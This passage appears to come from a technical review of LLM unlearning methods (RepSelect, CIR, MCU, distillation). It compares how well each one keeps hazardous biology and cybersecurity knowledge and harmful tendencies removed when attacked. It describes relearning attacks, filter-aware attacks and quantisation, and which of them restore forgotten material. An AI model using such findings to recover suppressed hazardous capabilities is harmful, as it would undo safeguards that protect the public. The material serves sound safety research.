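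The absolute figures are easier to interpret. These are average answer probabilities per token for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP biology:

| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on biology web text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
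| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

The strongest attack restored less than 2 of the 14 points that RepSelect had removed. When the models wrote their own answers, they produced 16.9% of the reference answer's words for RepSelect after the attack, 25.2% for the best older method and 28.3% for the original model. RepSelect lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, without a model that never learned these facts for comparison, we can't tell whether such a model would also score 3.8%.

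Forgetting was much less durable for tendencies. On animal abuse, RepSelect lowered Llama's probability of giving the harmful answer from 15.6% to 12.8%, but the attack raised it to 17.8%, higher than before unlearning. Qwen's probability fell from 12.8% to 9.0% and then rose to 18.3%. The attack also makes the original models more harmful, so RepSelect still had some effect. But the attacker trained the models on hundreds of examples of the behaviour, which can teach the behaviour to a model that has lost it. Sondej and Yang had warned that filtering out common directions might work poorly for tendencies, because the harmful representations are common in ordinary text.

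RepSelect's results also suggest that the 0.1% limit does not apply generally, because allowing more disruption did make forgetting more robust. When Sondej and colleagues raised the allowed divergence 100-fold, from 0.003 to 0.3, the biology answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7% to 0.5%. MMLU accuracy held up until a divergence of about 0.03, then dropped sharply, to 49% at the loosest limit.

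### Attackers who know about the filter

If RepSelect makes its changes in weak directions, an attacker might target those directions. Sondej and colleagues tested two versions of this attack. In one, the attacker computes the strong directions from their own data and applies RepSelect's filter to every fine-tuning step. In the other, the attacker removes the top 512 directions completely and trains only in the remaining ones.

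Both recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning. On biology, the first raised Llama's answer probability from 1.7% to 2.3%, compared with 3.3% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same model. The second reached 2.7%, compared with 3.8% in the table above. This makes sense if the weak directions represent details of particular facts, because the attacker trains on different facts and learns nothing about the ones being tested. An attacker who has the missing facts could retrain the model on them, but would already know what the model was supposed to forget.

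They also tried sharpness-aware unlearning, which makes forgetting less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Combined with NPO, it left an answer probability of 15.6% after fine-tuning, slightly worse than NPO alone. They reused NPO's settings without tuning the method separately, so this result may understate how well it works. But Fan and colleagues' largest gains from the method also came with much more disruption than this comparison allowed.

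### Does other research confirm the explanation?

CIR and RepSelect share their first two authors, so their agreement is weak confirmation. A team with no authors in common published *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* in May 2026, with its own measurements of how much of the change relearning reverses in each direction. The team took the principal components $v_k$ of feed-forward outputs on forget text and defined

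$$\text{Recovery}_k=\frac{(h_u-h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k},$$

where $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the outputs before unlearning, after it and after relearning. If unlearning moves an output from 5 to 2 along some direction and the attack moves it back to 4.7, recovery is 90%.

Gradient ascent mostly changed the few strongest directions, where recovery was often above 90%. Recovery was much lower in the weak directions. The same pattern appeared with NPO, RMU, and Sondej and Yang's loss, and when unlearning was done by training small add-on matrices.

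Their theory treats the network as linear near its current weights and predicts that, after $T$ steps of relearning, recovery along a direction with variance $\sigma_k^2$ is about

$$1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the attack has recovered 95% of the change in one direction, it will have recovered only 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. For a weight matrix, the rate depends on the variance of the activations times that of the output gradients. Moving an update to directions with a tenth of the variance on each side should therefore slow recovery a hundredfold, which may be why filtering both sides helps. But slower recovery is not removal, and the theory assumes plain gradient descent, so an attacker using AdamW could narrow the gap.

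The team also designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the mean and the strongest components from the representations before computing the loss, while CIR filters the update afterward. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions after a relearning attack on Llama 3.1 8B. "Years" contains the dates of historical events.

| Loss and filter | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
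| Original model, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU with MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5% | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| RMU with both | 43.3% | 39.5% | 33.7% |
| Sondej and Yang's loss | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| The same with MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| The same with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| The same with both | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

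CIR helped in every case and usually did much less damage. With Sondej and Yang's loss, it kept MMLU accuracy near 65% on all three datasets, compared with 59% to 62% without it. MCU alone usually made little difference, but it helped more when combined with CIR. Adding MCU to CIR also helped with Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

A control experiment supports the focus on strong directions. When MCU removed random or middling components instead of the strongest ones, accuracy after the attack was about the same as with CIR alone. But the tests were small. If the team held out a fifth of the questions, as described, the biology test had only about 29, so differences of three or four points could be noise. MCU was also sensitive to its settings. On biology, leaving the mean in place raised accuracy after the attack to 35.4%, which is worse than CIR alone.

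The paper is a partly independent confirmation. The researchers and measurements are new, but the paper reuses Sondej and Yang's WMDP questions and texts, their loss, and their way of stopping unlearning and measuring accuracy. However, even with CIR, most of the change in the layers' outputs was in the strong directions, and relearning recovered those best. CIR still made forgetting more robust, so the amount of change in strong output directions can't be the whole explanation.

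Sharpness-aware training did better here than in RepSelect's comparison. Combined with CIR and the loss from Sondej and Yang, it gave 28.5% on cybersecurity, lower than any result in the table, but it did slightly worse than CIR alone on biology.

### Can editing an existing model remove knowledge?

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* casts doubt on whether any method that starts from the original weights can be robust. In its main experiment, the researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, only on English. The oracle served as an ideal target for unlearning Korean. They trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two almost completely agreed. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it.

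A randomly initialised model trained to match the same oracle relearned about as fast as the oracle. The result was the same when the task was to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

Training a new model to imitate another is called distillation, and the researchers propose it as a remedy. They first unlearn with an ordinary method and then distil the result into a new model. To save computation, they can also damage the unlearned model and repair it by distillation:

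$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta$ are the unlearned weights, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of the noise. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the model more robust but also took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, it was as robust as a model trained without the unwanted data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

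The results on WMDP were weaker. With Gemma 2 2B, distillation slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by nearly five points, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data.

Sondej and colleagues reply that distillation takes about as much compute as training a model from scratch, and that RepSelect shows unlearning in place can be robust. This is compatible with the oracle experiment, which shows that matching the right outputs doesn't guarantee removal. That experiment let training change the weights in any direction, whereas RepSelect, which also uses a loss on the outputs, restricts the directions of the update.

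The tasks also differ. RepSelect removed a few hundred specific facts, and its attacker tried to recover them by training on other facts. The distillation experiments removed a whole language or type of arithmetic, and the attacker trained directly on the missing ability. RepSelect's success on facts therefore doesn't show that it could remove a broad skill, and its results on animal abuse give reason to doubt that it could. Testing both methods on the same model with the same attack, and comparing the results with a model that never learned the material, would show how close editing in place can come to real removal.
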